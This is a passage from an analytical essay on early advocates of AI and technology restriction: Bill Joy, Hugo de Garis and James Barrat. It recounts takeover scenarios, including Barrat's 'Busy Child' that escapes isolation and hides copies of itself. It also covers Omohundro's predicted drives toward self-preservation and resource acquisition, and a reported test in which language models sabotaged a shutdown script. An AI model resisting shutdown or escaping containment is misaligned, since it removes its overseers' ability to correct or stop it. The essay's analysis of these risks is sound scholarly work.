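Dertouzos added that chips "getting faster doesn't mean they'll get smarter". He was right that Joy had left a gap in his reasoning, and nobody in 2000 knew how to close it. Developers have since found that training larger models with more computation makes them more capable. Faster chips were not enough on their own, but they mattered much more than Dertouzos allowed.

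John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid criticized Joy's argument in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They agreed that self-replication was a profound challenge but objected to the "tunnel vision" of technological prophecy, in which technology advances while everything around it stands still, so that threats look enormous and solutions insignificant. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* recalls that in the 1950s enthusiasts expected a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse, and neither came about.

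Their account explains the fate of many predictions, including some of Joy's. But social correction takes time, and it works best when people can see a harm and recover from it. With a plague or a runaway replicator, people might not be able to do either. The nuclear comparison also supports Joy more than they may have intended. Household reactors never appeared partly because they made no economic sense, but society also restrained nuclear technology through licensing, inspections and treaties. Restriction is one way a society corrects itself, so someone who trusts social correction needn't oppose it.

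Other critics offered alternatives. In 2001 the sociologist James Hughes argued for regulating dangerous technologies instead of relinquishing them. The two proposals differ less than they seem to, because Joy's plan depended on inspectors and a strict regulator can ban things. In 2010 the legal scholar John McGinnis argued that governments should fund research into safe AI instead of trying to regulate AI development. A government can do this alone, without verifying what its rivals are doing, which is a large practical advantage over relinquishment. It would be the better policy if researchers could make AGI safe before anyone built a dangerous one. But funding safety research does not by itself slow AGI development, so McGinnis's approach fails if making AGI safe takes longer than building it. The 2014 survey of AGI risk also agreed with the critics about the feasibility of relinquishment.

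### Joy's later views

Joy signed a contract for a book on the same theme and moved into a New York hotel room full of books about plague and nuclear explosions. He was there on 11 September 2001. That December, he and Kurzweil recorded a discussion for the Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001) about whether people should embrace such a future or try to stop it.

By the end of 2003 he had left Sun. He told Reiss, "I stand by everything I wrote", and said that very few of the criticisms had been well considered. He had written two manuscripts of the book. The first was a wake-up call, which he thought nobody needed after the attacks of 2001. The second contained prescriptions, and he was holding it back because he wasn't satisfied with them. Three years after calling relinquishment the only realistic alternative, Joy did not think he could explain convincingly how to bring it about.

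Joy also changed his mind about who should enforce relinquishment. The essay called for verification on an unprecedented scale, but in 2003 he said that centralised strategies don't work and that he was not asking the government to act. He thought scientists should police themselves and international organisations should encourage ethical behaviour. He answered "Catastrophe" when Reiss asked what would make scientists accept this.

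In a 2006 TED talk, *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*, Joy spent much of his time on cheap computers, new materials and medicine. He had joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which had just raised $200 million for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. His tone had softened, and Danaylov took the talk as evidence that he had become "cautiously optimistic", but the transcript doesn't suggest that he had dropped his argument. Joy said these innovations would not solve the larger problem he had described in *Wired*, because "you can't solve a problem with the management of technology with more technology." He still wanted to limit access to certain information, and acknowledged how hard this was for people who valued free speech.

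Joy now proposed to use markets too. A company doing something that might cause a catastrophe would have to insure itself against the cost. A drug company, for example, would have to persuade an actuary, rather than a regulator, that its drug was safe. This might work well for ordinary medicines, but it is much less suitable for the dangers in his essay, because actuaries have no record of past extinctions to base a premium on, and no insurer could pay the claim.

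In an interview with Huang the same year, *How much do we need to know?* (2006), Joy said he did not believe that humans would become extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". His essay had quoted the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30 per cent, along with Kurzweil's view that humanity had a better than even chance of surviving. Joy was clearly less worried about extinction in 2006 than the essay had suggested, though this is not quite a retraction, because he had not given a figure of his own. Most of his examples in 2006 were biological, and he didn't mention AI in the TED talk.

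In *Oral History of Bill Joy*, Bochannek (2011) asked Joy whether the fears in his essay had materialised. Joy replied that the issues "still bear down on us" but that climate change had become almost more pressing. He also referred to the attacks of 2001 and the nuclear accident then unfolding in Japan. Both show how difficult it can be to foresee or contain a disaster, but neither is good evidence for his original thesis. He had told Huang that the attackers used early twentieth-century technology, and a nuclear power station is the sort of large facility that he said the new dangers wouldn't need. He said he had chosen to work on clean energy because he was not very good at policy and found it depressing.

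The journalist Steven Levy raised AI with Joy in a 2017 interview, part of which appears in Afflictor's *The City Becomes A Simulation Of Itself*. Joy considered genetic technology the most dangerous, since its products could be contagious, but he saw clear risks in AI too. "I don't know how to slow the thing down," he said, so he had decided to create things that people needed instead of trying to prevent the things that threatened them. He still believed in the danger, but he had more or less conceded to his critics that restriction was not feasible, at least as far as his own efforts were concerned.

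More recently he spoke to computer science students at Berkeley about computing from 1975 to 2025. The abstract, in CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, lists "some thoughts on managing technology" and the future of AI computing among his topics. It also describes Joy as an investor in and unpaid adviser to a company called Nodra.AI. None of this shows what he thinks of AGI. A person can invest in an AI company and still want limits on the most powerful systems, as statements by several AI executives show.

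No known record shows Joy signing, endorsing or opposing a pause appeal. He is not among the prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute displayed under its 2023 letter, though he could be among the many others who signed it.

### The essay since 2023

People are still discovering the essay. James Pethokoukis, a writer on economic policy who favours rapid technological progress, marked its anniversary in April 2024 with *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*. He noted that social media users had rediscovered it and that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had recently posted about it. Tan's post shows interest in the essay, but it isn't evidence that he agrees with it or wants any technology relinquished.

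Pethokoukis denied that Joy had been prescient. He wrote that the kind of nanomachines Joy feared were still science fiction, that gene editing looked more promising than frightening, and that AI had only recently become powerful enough to deserve a serious debate about whether the future would need people, "at least as workers". He saw the essay mainly as a sign of how confident everyone had been in 2000 that the technology boom would continue. Joy did expect technology to advance about as fast as the optimists did, though he disagreed with them about where it was heading.

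Pethokoukis also suggested that the essay may have helped hold nanotechnology back. The US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2000, never pursued Drexler's assemblers, possibly because of dangers like those Joy described. The evidence for this is thin. Many scientists doubted that assemblers were possible, and physicists had told Joy in the 1990s that nanotechnology might not work. Those doubts would have been reason enough for officials to fund better coatings and materials instead.

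If Pethokoukis is right, however, this weakens his claim that the absence of nanomachines counts against Joy's foresight, because a warning that persuades people to avoid a technology will look mistaken afterwards. A kind of relinquishment would also have happened without a treaty or inspectors, simply because funders lost interest.

He stresses what this may have cost. The economist Eli Dourado had estimated that even a 1 per cent chance of doubling the world's economic output would make it worth about a trillion dollars to bring nanotechnology forward by a year. The sum is reasonable given world output of around $100 trillion, but it includes only the good outcome. Anyone who counts a 1 per cent chance of enormous wealth should also count a 1 per cent chance that replicators destroy the biosphere, which would be worth far more than a trillion dollars to avoid.

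Readers who agree with Joy usually agree about the danger. The Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer, an early example, answered Joy's essay in a newspaper article in March 2000. He republished the article as *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015), calling the essay an "antitechnology manifesto". A commenter remarked that Sawyer had agreed with Joy about the dangers of AI. The commenter disagreed with both men but admitted that the cost of being wrong "might be too high to risk". That is close to Joy's reasoning, but it leaves open whether relinquishment would reduce the risk.

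Some people now give similar warnings without mentioning Joy. In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said that dealing with the risks of AI should be "the world's top priority" and accused the technology industry of knowingly playing them down (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Joy made a similar complaint about the industry in 2000. That complaint is only partly fair today, because several heads of AI companies signed the extinction statement of May 2023, though they went on building. Joy expected commercial pressure to keep companies quiet about the danger and did not foresee that they might discuss it openly and still continue.

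### A scorecard of Joy's predictions

Gates's longer essay of the same month is relevant to several of the forecasts. He expected AI to disrupt law, medicine and software development within a decade, and he named cyberattacks and biological risks as a second major concern, according to the International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be 'Worst Source of Injustice'* (2026).

| Prediction | What Joy wrote in 2000 | State in 2026 | Recent source |
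|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A million times the personal computers of 2000, by 2030 | Not yet due | MIRI's 2025 draft treaty: frontier training uses thousands of specialised chips |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Enabling breakthrough "quite likely" within 20 years | Wrong on the date | Pethokoukis (2024): still science fiction |
| Engineered pathogens | Genetic engineering gives the power to create a selective plague | Greater capability, but no known engineered pandemic | International Business Times (2026): Gates warns of AI-enabled biological risks |
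| Machine intelligence | Intelligent robots possible by 2030 | Largely on course for software, not for a robot species | International Business Times (2026): AI can do much cognitive work directly |
| Empowered individuals | Knowledge alone will allow mass destruction | Partly borne out, most clearly in cyberattacks | International Business Times (2026): AI lowers the skill and resources that attackers need |

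Joy's prediction about computing power matters less than he thought. He compared single machines, but AI developers link thousands of chips together, so they did not have to wait for a personal computer a million times faster. Joy had also become more cautious by 2003, when he expected Moore's law to end around 2014, with another hundredfold improvement still to come from conventional silicon.

Joy was plainly wrong about nanomachines. Nobody had built an assembler by 2020, twenty years after his essay, and nobody has announced one since. The error was significant because gray goo was his most vivid example of a laboratory accident that could end life on Earth.

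Joy's prediction about engineered pathogens is harder to judge because he predicted a capability and gave no date for an attack. Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which he called "almost shockingly powerful" in 2017, have made biological engineering much easier. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, but the pandemic bore out his 2006 remark that societies are bad at preparing for things they have not experienced. Gates's warning shows that the concern persists, but it does not measure how likely an attack is.

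Joy's most accurate predictions were about machine intelligence. He expected it by about 2030, which many experts in 2000 would have considered far too early, and AI systems can now do much of the cognitive work he had in mind. He was roughly right about the date, but his reasons were somewhat wrong, because he expected intelligence to arrive in robots that reproduced themselves rather than in programs running in data centres.

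Joy's prediction about individuals seems partly right. If Gates is right, criminals with little technical skill can now attempt attacks that once took experts, which is close to what Joy feared. But Joy also wrote that the new technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials", which is wrong about training frontier AI, because that requires huge data centres and chips that very few firms can make. His claim is closer to the truth about copying and using a model that someone else has trained. Restricting AI is therefore more practical than Joy's premises implied, provided that governments act before or during training, while there are still large facilities to inspect.

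## Hugo de Garis and the predicted war over AGI

The 2014 survey discussed Hugo de Garis under relinquishment, along with Joy, who wanted people to give up certain technologies before anyone had built them. De Garis spent his career trying to build artificial brains. He predicted that a mass movement would rise against AGI and that the dispute would end in a war that would kill billions of people. He was not a leader of that movement, since he argued both for and against building AGI and eventually sided with the builders.

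### A brain builder who called himself a Cosmist

De Garis, an Australian who trained in mathematics and physics, took a doctorate in AI in Brussels and then moved to Japan. He headed the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, according to a seminar biography from the Krasnow Institute at George Mason University. He evolved electronic circuits instead of designing them. A computer would generate many small neural networks, test them, keep the best and randomly alter those for the next round. In 1997 the group hired an American firm to design a machine that could evolve a network of more than 1,000 artificial neurons in about a second, according to Times Higher Education. An engineer would then connect 64,000 of these networks into a brain.

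De Garis had hoped to have an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In February of that year, he wrote in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (de Garis, 2001) that his team was only starting to build one with nearly 100 million. He was too optimistic about his own project, which is a reason for caution about his longer forecasts. He later worked in Utah and China, and retired in 2010.

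De Garis coined terms for the dispute he expected. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine of godlike intelligence, well beyond what most writers mean by superintelligence. Cosmists want to build artilects and accept the risk that the machines will exterminate humanity. Terrans oppose building them because of that risk. Cyborgs (called "Cyborgists" in Danaylov (2012), *Hugo de Garis on AI*) want to become artilects by adding components to their brains.

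In the essay, de Garis asked himself which side he was on and answered, "I'm both." But he added that human extinction would be a lesser tragedy than never seeing artilects born. In a draft of his book *The Artilect War* from the same year, de Garis (2001) explained that he had avoided taking a side for about ten years, until friends accused him of hypocrisy. He then chose, and wrote that he was publicly a Terran and privately a Cosmist. He was raising the alarm because he thought people should have the chance to stop the Cosmists if a majority wanted to, and because he dreaded going down in history as the "father of gigadeath".

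De Garis thought it would be premature to halt work on artificial brains, because for the next 30 to 40 years robots would take over boring and dangerous jobs. He wanted the discussion to start early enough for people to decide before the machines became very intelligent. He accepted that the danger was real, but he left the decision about restriction to others and personally leaned against it. He also doubted that restriction could work, since he expected enormous commercial and military pressure to build artilects.

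### The steps to war

The book came out in 2005, and its argument starts from the physics of computation. De Garis gave the calculations in a 2008 conference paper, also titled *The Artilect War*. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that signal at up to 10 bits per second, so it processes about 10¹⁶ bits per second. If Moore's law continued until about 2020, engineers would be able to store one bit on a single atom. A handheld object has about 10²⁴ atoms. If each could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second, 10²⁴ times as many as the brain. An artilect the size of an asteroid would process 10⁵² bits per second.

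Chip makers did not come close to one bit per atom by 2020. The calculations also measure switching speed, not intelligence. De Garis acknowledged this, noting that the supercomputers of 2008 were already close to the brain's processing rate without being intelligent. He expected neuroscientists to supply the missing knowledge by exploring the brain with molecular robots. But his argument doesn't depend on such enormous numbers, because a machine only somewhat more capable than people would raise the same question about who was in control.

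His next step was that people could not compromise. They would either build artilects or not, and Terrans would accept only zero risk. De Garis considered three ways out and rejected them all:

- People could merge with machines. But he calculated that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain, so anyone with such an implant would be an "artilect in human disguise", and Terrans would hate cyborgs as much as artilects.
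- Cosmists could leave and build their artilects in deep space. But the artilects could come back.
- Builders could test each machine before releasing it. But evolved circuits would be too complex for anyone to predict, and a machine of human-level intelligence might become uncontrollable during the test.

De Garis's point about testing remains valid. Developers now train neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers step by step rather than by breeding circuits, but they still can't reliably predict a system's behaviour by examining its parts. He foresaw this from his own work, in which he usually did not try to understand how his evolved modules worked.

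The claim that people could not compromise is much weaker. De Garis wrote that Terrans would ban artilects only "beyond a certain intelligence level", and people can argue about where to set that level, raise it later or attach conditions to it. He also imagined Terrans policing brain builders under global legal limits, with life imprisonment or execution for offenders. This regime would be brutal, but if it worked, the Terrans would not need a war.

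The war would start because the Terrans would have to strike before artilects existed. They could hope to defeat the Cosmists, who are human, but would have no chance against artilects. In the 2008 paper, de Garis has the Terrans seize the world government that he expected by mid-century and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves beforehand.

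This is the most serious part of his argument, and it resembles a familiar problem between states. A country that expects its rival to become much stronger has a reason to attack early, though less so when each side can verify what the other is doing. The Terrans would also have no need to kill anyone if they could shut down the machines, and today the most powerful AI systems depend on large data centres that are hard to hide. De Garis imagined a fight against people because he expected brain building to become the world's largest industry and thought artilects could eventually be small enough to hold in the hand.

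De Garis's estimate of the war's death toll is weak. He plotted the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second World War (50 to 100 million), and extended the curve to billions by the late twenty-first century. Three wars that he picked for their size don't establish a trend, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. At best, the curve suggests how deadly another great war might be, but it gives no reason to expect one over AGI.

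### Why the 2014 survey listed him twice

Sotala and Yampolskiy list de Garis under two headings that seem to contradict each other, "Let them kill us" and "Outlaw AGI". He appears under the first for his values, since he thought the survival of one planet's inhabitants irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and under the second for his prediction of war.

De Garis appears under "Outlaw AGI" because his prediction of war resembles a premise that others had used to argue for a ban on a different technology. The bioethicist George Annas and his colleagues had predicted a war between unmodified humans and genetically engineered "posthumans", and had concluded that governments should ban cloning and inheritable modifications. Sotala and Yampolskiy remarked that someone who accepts this reasoning could extend it to AGI. De Garis did not himself conclude that AGI should be banned. Sotala and Yampolskiy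 also cited him among the sources for an argument against restriction, that limits on research might encourage other countries to build AGI faster.

Sotala and Yampolskiy rejected de Garis's view of extinction. He had defended it with a story about an alien who visits the early Earth and alters its bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything more complex. Beethoven would then never exist, and de Garis thought refusing to build artilects would be a similar loss. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that he was equating intelligence with value. Drawing on Bostrom, they pointed out that very intelligent machines might not be conscious, and might have no use for humour, love or art. This is a good reply, because a symphony matters mainly to beings who can enjoy it. They also thought people could improve on today's humanity without anyone having to die.

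### How people received him

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, an essay he wrote in 1989 for a philosophy journal, de Garis (1990) already expected the question of ultra-intelligent machines to become the main issue in global politics. Philosophers took little notice. He tried to persuade the ethicist Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics", and in 2008 he was still complaining that most philosophers were unaware of the issue.

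Futurists and television producers were more interested. In *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, Finney (1997) summarised de Garis's *Wired* interview for the Extropians, a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, and compared his scenario with Hans Moravec's, in which the machines move into space and leave the Earth alone for some time. In 2000 the Discovery Channel filmed de Garis for three weeks. A member of the same list complained in *Hugo de Garis* that the programme was sensationalist, with its nuclear bomb and human skulls, and found it disturbing to compare intelligence to explosives. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was kinder in a profile also called *Hugo de Garis*, where he described the brain-building work as "fascinating, visionary" science.

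By 2012, de Garis was best known for what Danaylov called his "doomsday book". The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci had read it as a religious apocalypse. That reading is fair for at least the Cosmist half, since de Garis himself called Cosmism a "scientist's religion". It also made it possible to treat the forecast as an interesting belief without asking whether it was likely to come true.

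The pause campaigns did not make de Garis an authority. They had little reason to quote someone who considered human extinction the lesser tragedy, and his talk of war would have helped their opponents.

Joe Allen, a populist critic of the technology industry, wrote *Countdown to Gigadeath* after the release of ChatGPT. In it he called de Garis's future the most gruesome that any transhumanist had imagined, and "also the most honest". He quoted de Garis's statement in the 2005 book that his ultimate goal is for at least part of humanity to "go Cosmist" and build artilects successfully. Allen thought de Garis was useful because he admitted what other technologists were too polite to say, that they would risk everyone's life to create a digital god.

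This is accurate about de Garis, but his willingness to accept extinction is poor evidence that people who build AI for profit or to cure diseases secretly accept it too. Allen also suggested that de Garis had helped China compete in AI through his years at Wuhan and Xiamen, though he conceded that nobody knows how much technology was transferred. De Garis's project there had a budget of 3 million yuan over four years, which is tiny for a national programme, and it used methods that the field has largely abandoned.

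In June 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation published *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), which features a 90-minute conversation with de Garis, apparently conducted by Yampolskiy. According to the accompanying summary, he is impressed by current AI systems and treats them almost as intellectual companions, but he doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over machines that keep improving themselves. He remains torn between admiration and fear, and his views have hardly changed in 25 years, even though the technology has turned out very differently from what he expected.

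### Terrans and Cosmists today

Effective accelerationism, a movement that formed online in 2022, is the closest thing to Cosmism today. Its founders wrote that they had no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence, and they justified rapid progress in cosmic terms. But many people who use the label mean only that they want faster technology and less regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) is probably the best-known statement of this attitude, expects AI to save lives and make people richer. He doesn't fit de Garis's definition of a Cosmist as someone who accepts the risk of human extinction for the sake of artilects.

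The pause campaigners also differ from de Garis's Terrans. Stop AI comes closest because it wants a permanent ban. PauseAI would allow more powerful systems once developers could guarantee their safety, but a Terran would never trust such a guarantee. Yudkowsky is even harder to classify because he worked for years on how to build a safe AGI before he called for a moratorium.

De Garis had no name for people who think that superintelligence could be both safe and worth building. He doubted that anyone could keep such machines friendly, so he thought people had to choose between building godlike machines and surviving. Much of the present argument is among people who want both superintelligence and survival, and who disagree about how long it will take to learn to build the machines safely. Some people have joined several camps at once. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and publicly launched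 an AI company a few months later. He also owns a company that makes brain implants, partly in the hope that they will help people keep up with AI.

Allen sounds like a Terran when he writes about "legacy humans", but he says he is agnostic about superhuman AI. He worries more about surveillance, military drones and the damage smartphones have already done. De Garis did not foresee opponents like this, who need not believe in artilects and may support restrictions for ordinary political reasons. It is hard to imagine them fighting a war to prevent something they don't expect to happen.

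### The forecast so far

De Garis was right that people would argue about whether to build superintelligence at all. The 2025 petition for a ban and the treaty MIRI drafted the same year both concerned superintelligence itself. He was also right that rivalry between the United States and China would make it hard to stop. He predicted in 2001 that neither country's defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead, and this is now one of the most common objections to a pause.

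He was less accurate about how opinion would divide. He used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He expected about 10 per cent to say yes, but usually 40 to 60 per cent did, and he thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. However, people who attend lectures on artilects are not a representative sample. The poll that Tegmark cited in 2023, in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, suggests that the wider public is more cautious, although the questions were different and someone can want a pause without wanting to give up superintelligence for good. De Garis also expected Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg political parties, but no major party has formed along these lines.

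The dispute arrived later than de Garis predicted. In 2001 he bet that it would be on everyone's mind "within a few years". According to Danaylov, in 2012 he thought it should be mainstream by 2014, partly because of a Hollywood film on which he was a consultant. It became a mainstream political issue only in 2023. He was more accurate about how it would begin. In the 2001 draft he wrote that researchers would voice their fears first and the general public would join in later. He also wrote that people would treat talking machines as amusing toys and joke about them, until a few years of improvement made people uneasy. This is a fairly good description of what happened with chatbots, although he expected many of the machines to be built into household robots.

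Opposition has so far been mostly lawful. Campaigners have written letters, held demonstrations and drafted treaties, and Stop AI's activists have used civil disobedience. De Garis predicted that assassinations of company heads and arson at robot factories would come before the war. The alleged attempt to firebomb Altman's house in April 2026 resembles these attacks, but one alleged attack by a man who belonged to neither protest group is not the organised violence de Garis described. The closest parallel to his predicted first strike is Yudkowsky's proposal that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, but that bombing would destroy a building to enforce an international agreement, whereas de Garis predicted the mass killing of people for their beliefs.

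De Garis predicted the war for the second half of the century, so nobody can yet say he was wrong. But his prediction depended on the length of what he called the "climbing time", a condition that people who retell the story tend to leave out. This was the period between the first signs of intelligence in machines and their explosive improvement. He expected it to begin no earlier than 2030 and last at least ten years. If it lasted less than about five years, he wrote, the debate would not have time to heat up and there would be no artilect war.

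It is hard to say when the climb began, or whether it will end as he imagined. If it began with GPT-4 in March 2023, his five years will run out in March 2028. Very rapid progress would therefore count against his most famous prediction, but he thought it might lead instead to a war between humans and artilects, which humans would have no chance of winning.

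## James Barrat and Our Final Invention

While De Garis spent years trying to interest philosophers in the danger of superintelligence, with little success, James Barrat wrote for the general public. He had made documentaries for National Geographic, the BBC and the Discovery Channel, often on archaeology. In 2000 he interviewed Kurzweil and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Before that, he wrote in his first book, he had been "drunk with AI's potential" (quoted in John 2016, *James Barrat's "Our Final Invention"*). *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention* (Danaylov 2013) attributes the change in his view to the interview with Clarke, who told him that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures, and that anything more intelligent would steer it instead.

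### The argument of the first book

*Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013. Barrat began with the intelligence explosion, an idea that I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Barrat calls this "a simple and elegant proof" in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a chapter that io9 published. It is not quite a proof, because Good assumed that each machine could keep finding large improvements. Those improvements might become harder to find, or depend on hardware that takes years to build.

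Barrat took his account of what the machine would do next from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who predicted that self-improving systems would develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, even if nobody programmed them in. For example, a chess-playing machine cannot win if it is switched off, and it can calculate more moves with more computers. Resisting shutdown and acquiring hardware would therefore help it achieve its goal, and would help with almost any other goal too.

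In the extracts in Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat adds that a machine planning far enough ahead might treat people as a future threat and eliminate them. His running example is the "Busy Child", a superintelligence that escapes the isolated computer where its makers keep it and hides copies of itself elsewhere. This is a serious worry about a machine that pursues one goal without limit, but it is less persuasive about a system with modest goals or one whose designers have made it accept being switched off.

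Barrat also thought that competition would push developers towards AGI before they knew how to control it. Berke writes in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a US Air Force journal, that Barrat drew "sinister conclusions" from Google's secrecy and from the projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Barrat compared the race to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but thought it lacked the same restraints. He expected researchers to work in secret, so everyone would assume that someone else was ahead, and the winner would be the first to confront the Busy Child.

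A competitor who believed Barrat would have no reason to race, because it would expect to lose control of the dangerous system it built. Developers keep going because they doubt the danger or expect to control what they build. Persuading them otherwise might slow the race without a treaty, which would be a good reason to spend a book on the warning.

The most original part of the book concerns Good. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. After Good died, Barrat visited his friends in Virginia, and Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written for an award in 1998 but never read aloud. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over, and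 he called people "lemmings". Barrat wrote that he too believed the intelligence explosion "wouldn't end well".

### What Barrat recommended

Barrat's stated purpose was to warn readers that extinction was likely "if we do not begin preparing very carefully now". Such preparation is much less than a ban. None of the sixteen chapter titles in his *Our final invention* (2013), which include "Four basic drives" and "A hard takeoff", refers to a remedy.

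Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, reviewed *Our Final Invention* for Scientific American's blog network. He counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do about the danger, which he called "regrettable". Baum was more willing than Barrat to recommend restriction. He wrote that people could either design safe AI or not design dangerous AI, and that measures to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI "should be pursued". He thought a ban on high-frequency trading might be a reasonable start. Barrat had stressed the economic and military pressures behind AI, but Baum believed people could harness these pressures because nobody has an interest in the destruction of humanity.

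Barrat may have doubted that a ban would work. His book quotes the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that laws against such advances would merely ensure that someone else made them. Barrat may not have fully agreed with Vinge, but the passage fits Barrat's own account of the race. Neither Baum nor Berke mentions Joy's idea of relinquishment when discussing the book, so relinquishment was probably not a prominent part of Barrat's case.

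"Restriction advocate" is therefore a poor description of Barrat in 2013. He compared AI with nuclear fission, which can "illuminate cities or incinerate them", and someone who sees AI that way may want controls on it without wanting to abandon it.

### How people received the book

Most of the early reviews were friendly, though some of the friendliest deserve less weight. Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat personally, that Barrat had sent him a free copy and cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, which features heavily in the book. He praised the book as a clear introduction and a counter to Kurzweil's optimism. He was less sure than Barrat that disaster was coming, but argued that the stakes were high enough for even a small chance of a major AI event to deserve serious attention, and he thought the chance was much higher than that of a major asteroid impact.

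The technology site Singularity Hub told readers they could skip coffee that week because the book would keep them "wide-awake". That line comes from Macmillan's promotional page for *Our Final Invention*, where the publisher quotes only praise. Danaylov called the book the most thoroughly researched reply to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* that he had read.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that Barrat had made a strong case for being "at least a little worried", according to a copy of the article held by the Oxford Martin School. He noted that Barrat had borrowed the core argument from Omohundro. Marcus pointed out that existing AI systems had no drive to preserve themselves or acquire resources, but accepted that this might change as machines became smarter.

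The most searching criticism came from Peter (2014), a blogger who already took the subject seriously. In a post also titled *Our Final Invention*, he described the book as Yudkowsky's ideas in a "slightly more organized but less rigorous style". He complained that Barrat dismissed sceptics as unwilling to think, when many of them had considered the argument and rejected an earlier step. He also asked why Barrat paid so little attention to the possibility that an AGI might take years to become superhuman. This complaint was fair, because a reader who gives a 1 per cent chance to the first AGI conquering the world needs to know whether that chance justifies action, but Barrat wrote mainly for people he could convince that doom was almost certain.

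Some members of the public were unimpressed. In an online discussion headed *Our Final Invention* (2013), one commenter advised people like Barrat to talk to programmers, because "Code is more brittle than they know." This was a reasonable point about hand-written software, which tends to fail in situations its programmer did not expect. It applies less well to the large neural networks that came later, which can handle a wide variety of requests.

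### The second book

Barrat added a preface to the 2023 edition of *Our Final Invention*. He wrote that he was glad many researchers had begun to give similar warnings, but frightened by how companies were releasing language models. His second book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in September 2025.

The central fear is the same in both books, but the second discusses existing systems in far more detail. *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, Barrat's own summary, starts with chatbots that invent academic studies and models that acquire skills nobody programmed. In 2013 he had warned that neural networks were "black boxes", whose designers could see what went in and came out but not what happened in between. In 2025 he quoted Stuart Russell saying much the same about products with hundreds of millions of users. Barrat also gives more space to misuse, including mass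 surveillance and automated weapons.

Barrat became gloomier too. Publishers Weekly's *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes him saying he doesn't "think we're going to make it". Yet he ends his summary by asking only for "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency". These requests are more definite than the careful preparation he asked for in 2013, but still vague. Oversight might mean anything from a reporting form to a regulator with the power to shut a laboratory. Transparency also does little about the black-box problem, since a company cannot disclose how its model works if it doesn't know.

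Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the head of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the same day. They shared Barrat's pessimism but proposed a much more drastic remedy. According to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, they wanted even a company founded to build safe superintelligence to shut down, and did not accept slower development instead. Their remedy at least fits the danger they describe. If Barrat really expects humanity to be destroyed, he needs to propose a stronger remedy or argue that none is possible, and his summary does neither.

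It is unclear whether Barrat would support a halt. He has no known public position on the March 2023 letter, a moratorium, or the petition against superintelligence that appeared about a month after his second book, *The Intelligence Explosion*. According to Kirkus Reviews, an expert in the book imagines rogue data centres that others must destroy to protect humanity. This resembles Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal, but Barrat's describing the scenario does not mean he endorses it.

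Reviewers of the new book gave Barrat little credit for having been early. Kirkus Reviews called it "gripping" and did not mention *Our Final Invention*. Publishers Weekly named the earlier book only in brackets, and concluded that the new one "frightens more than it convinces" because Barrat left out most alternative views. Peter had made a similar complaint eleven years earlier.

### Four claims from 2013

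Peter thought Barrat's weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours, and that claim still has little support. The publisher's description, which Reactor reprinted, said that AI could match human intelligence "in as little as a decade". AI advanced enormously in that decade, but it took years of successive training runs, which lasted weeks or months in large data centres.

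A December 2025 Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treated automated AI research as something companies could build, which might then advance the industry rapidly. Companies already delegate part of their research to AI systems under human supervision, so some of the feedback that Good described now exists. No one yet knows how fast progress would be if people were no longer needed. Gradual progress before that point doesn't rule out a sudden jump afterward, though the need for chips and electricity makes a jump within hours hard to believe.

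Barrat's claim about self-preservation has held up better. Marcus was right when he objected in 2013 that no AI system behaved this way. But in 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research reported that some language models had sabotaged a shutdown script, without being programmed to, so that they could continue working on a set of simple problems. The test was artificial, and it does not establish Barrat's claim that self-preservation is inherent in every goal-driven system. A model might also resist shutdown because its training rewarded finishing tasks, in which case different training might remove the behaviour.

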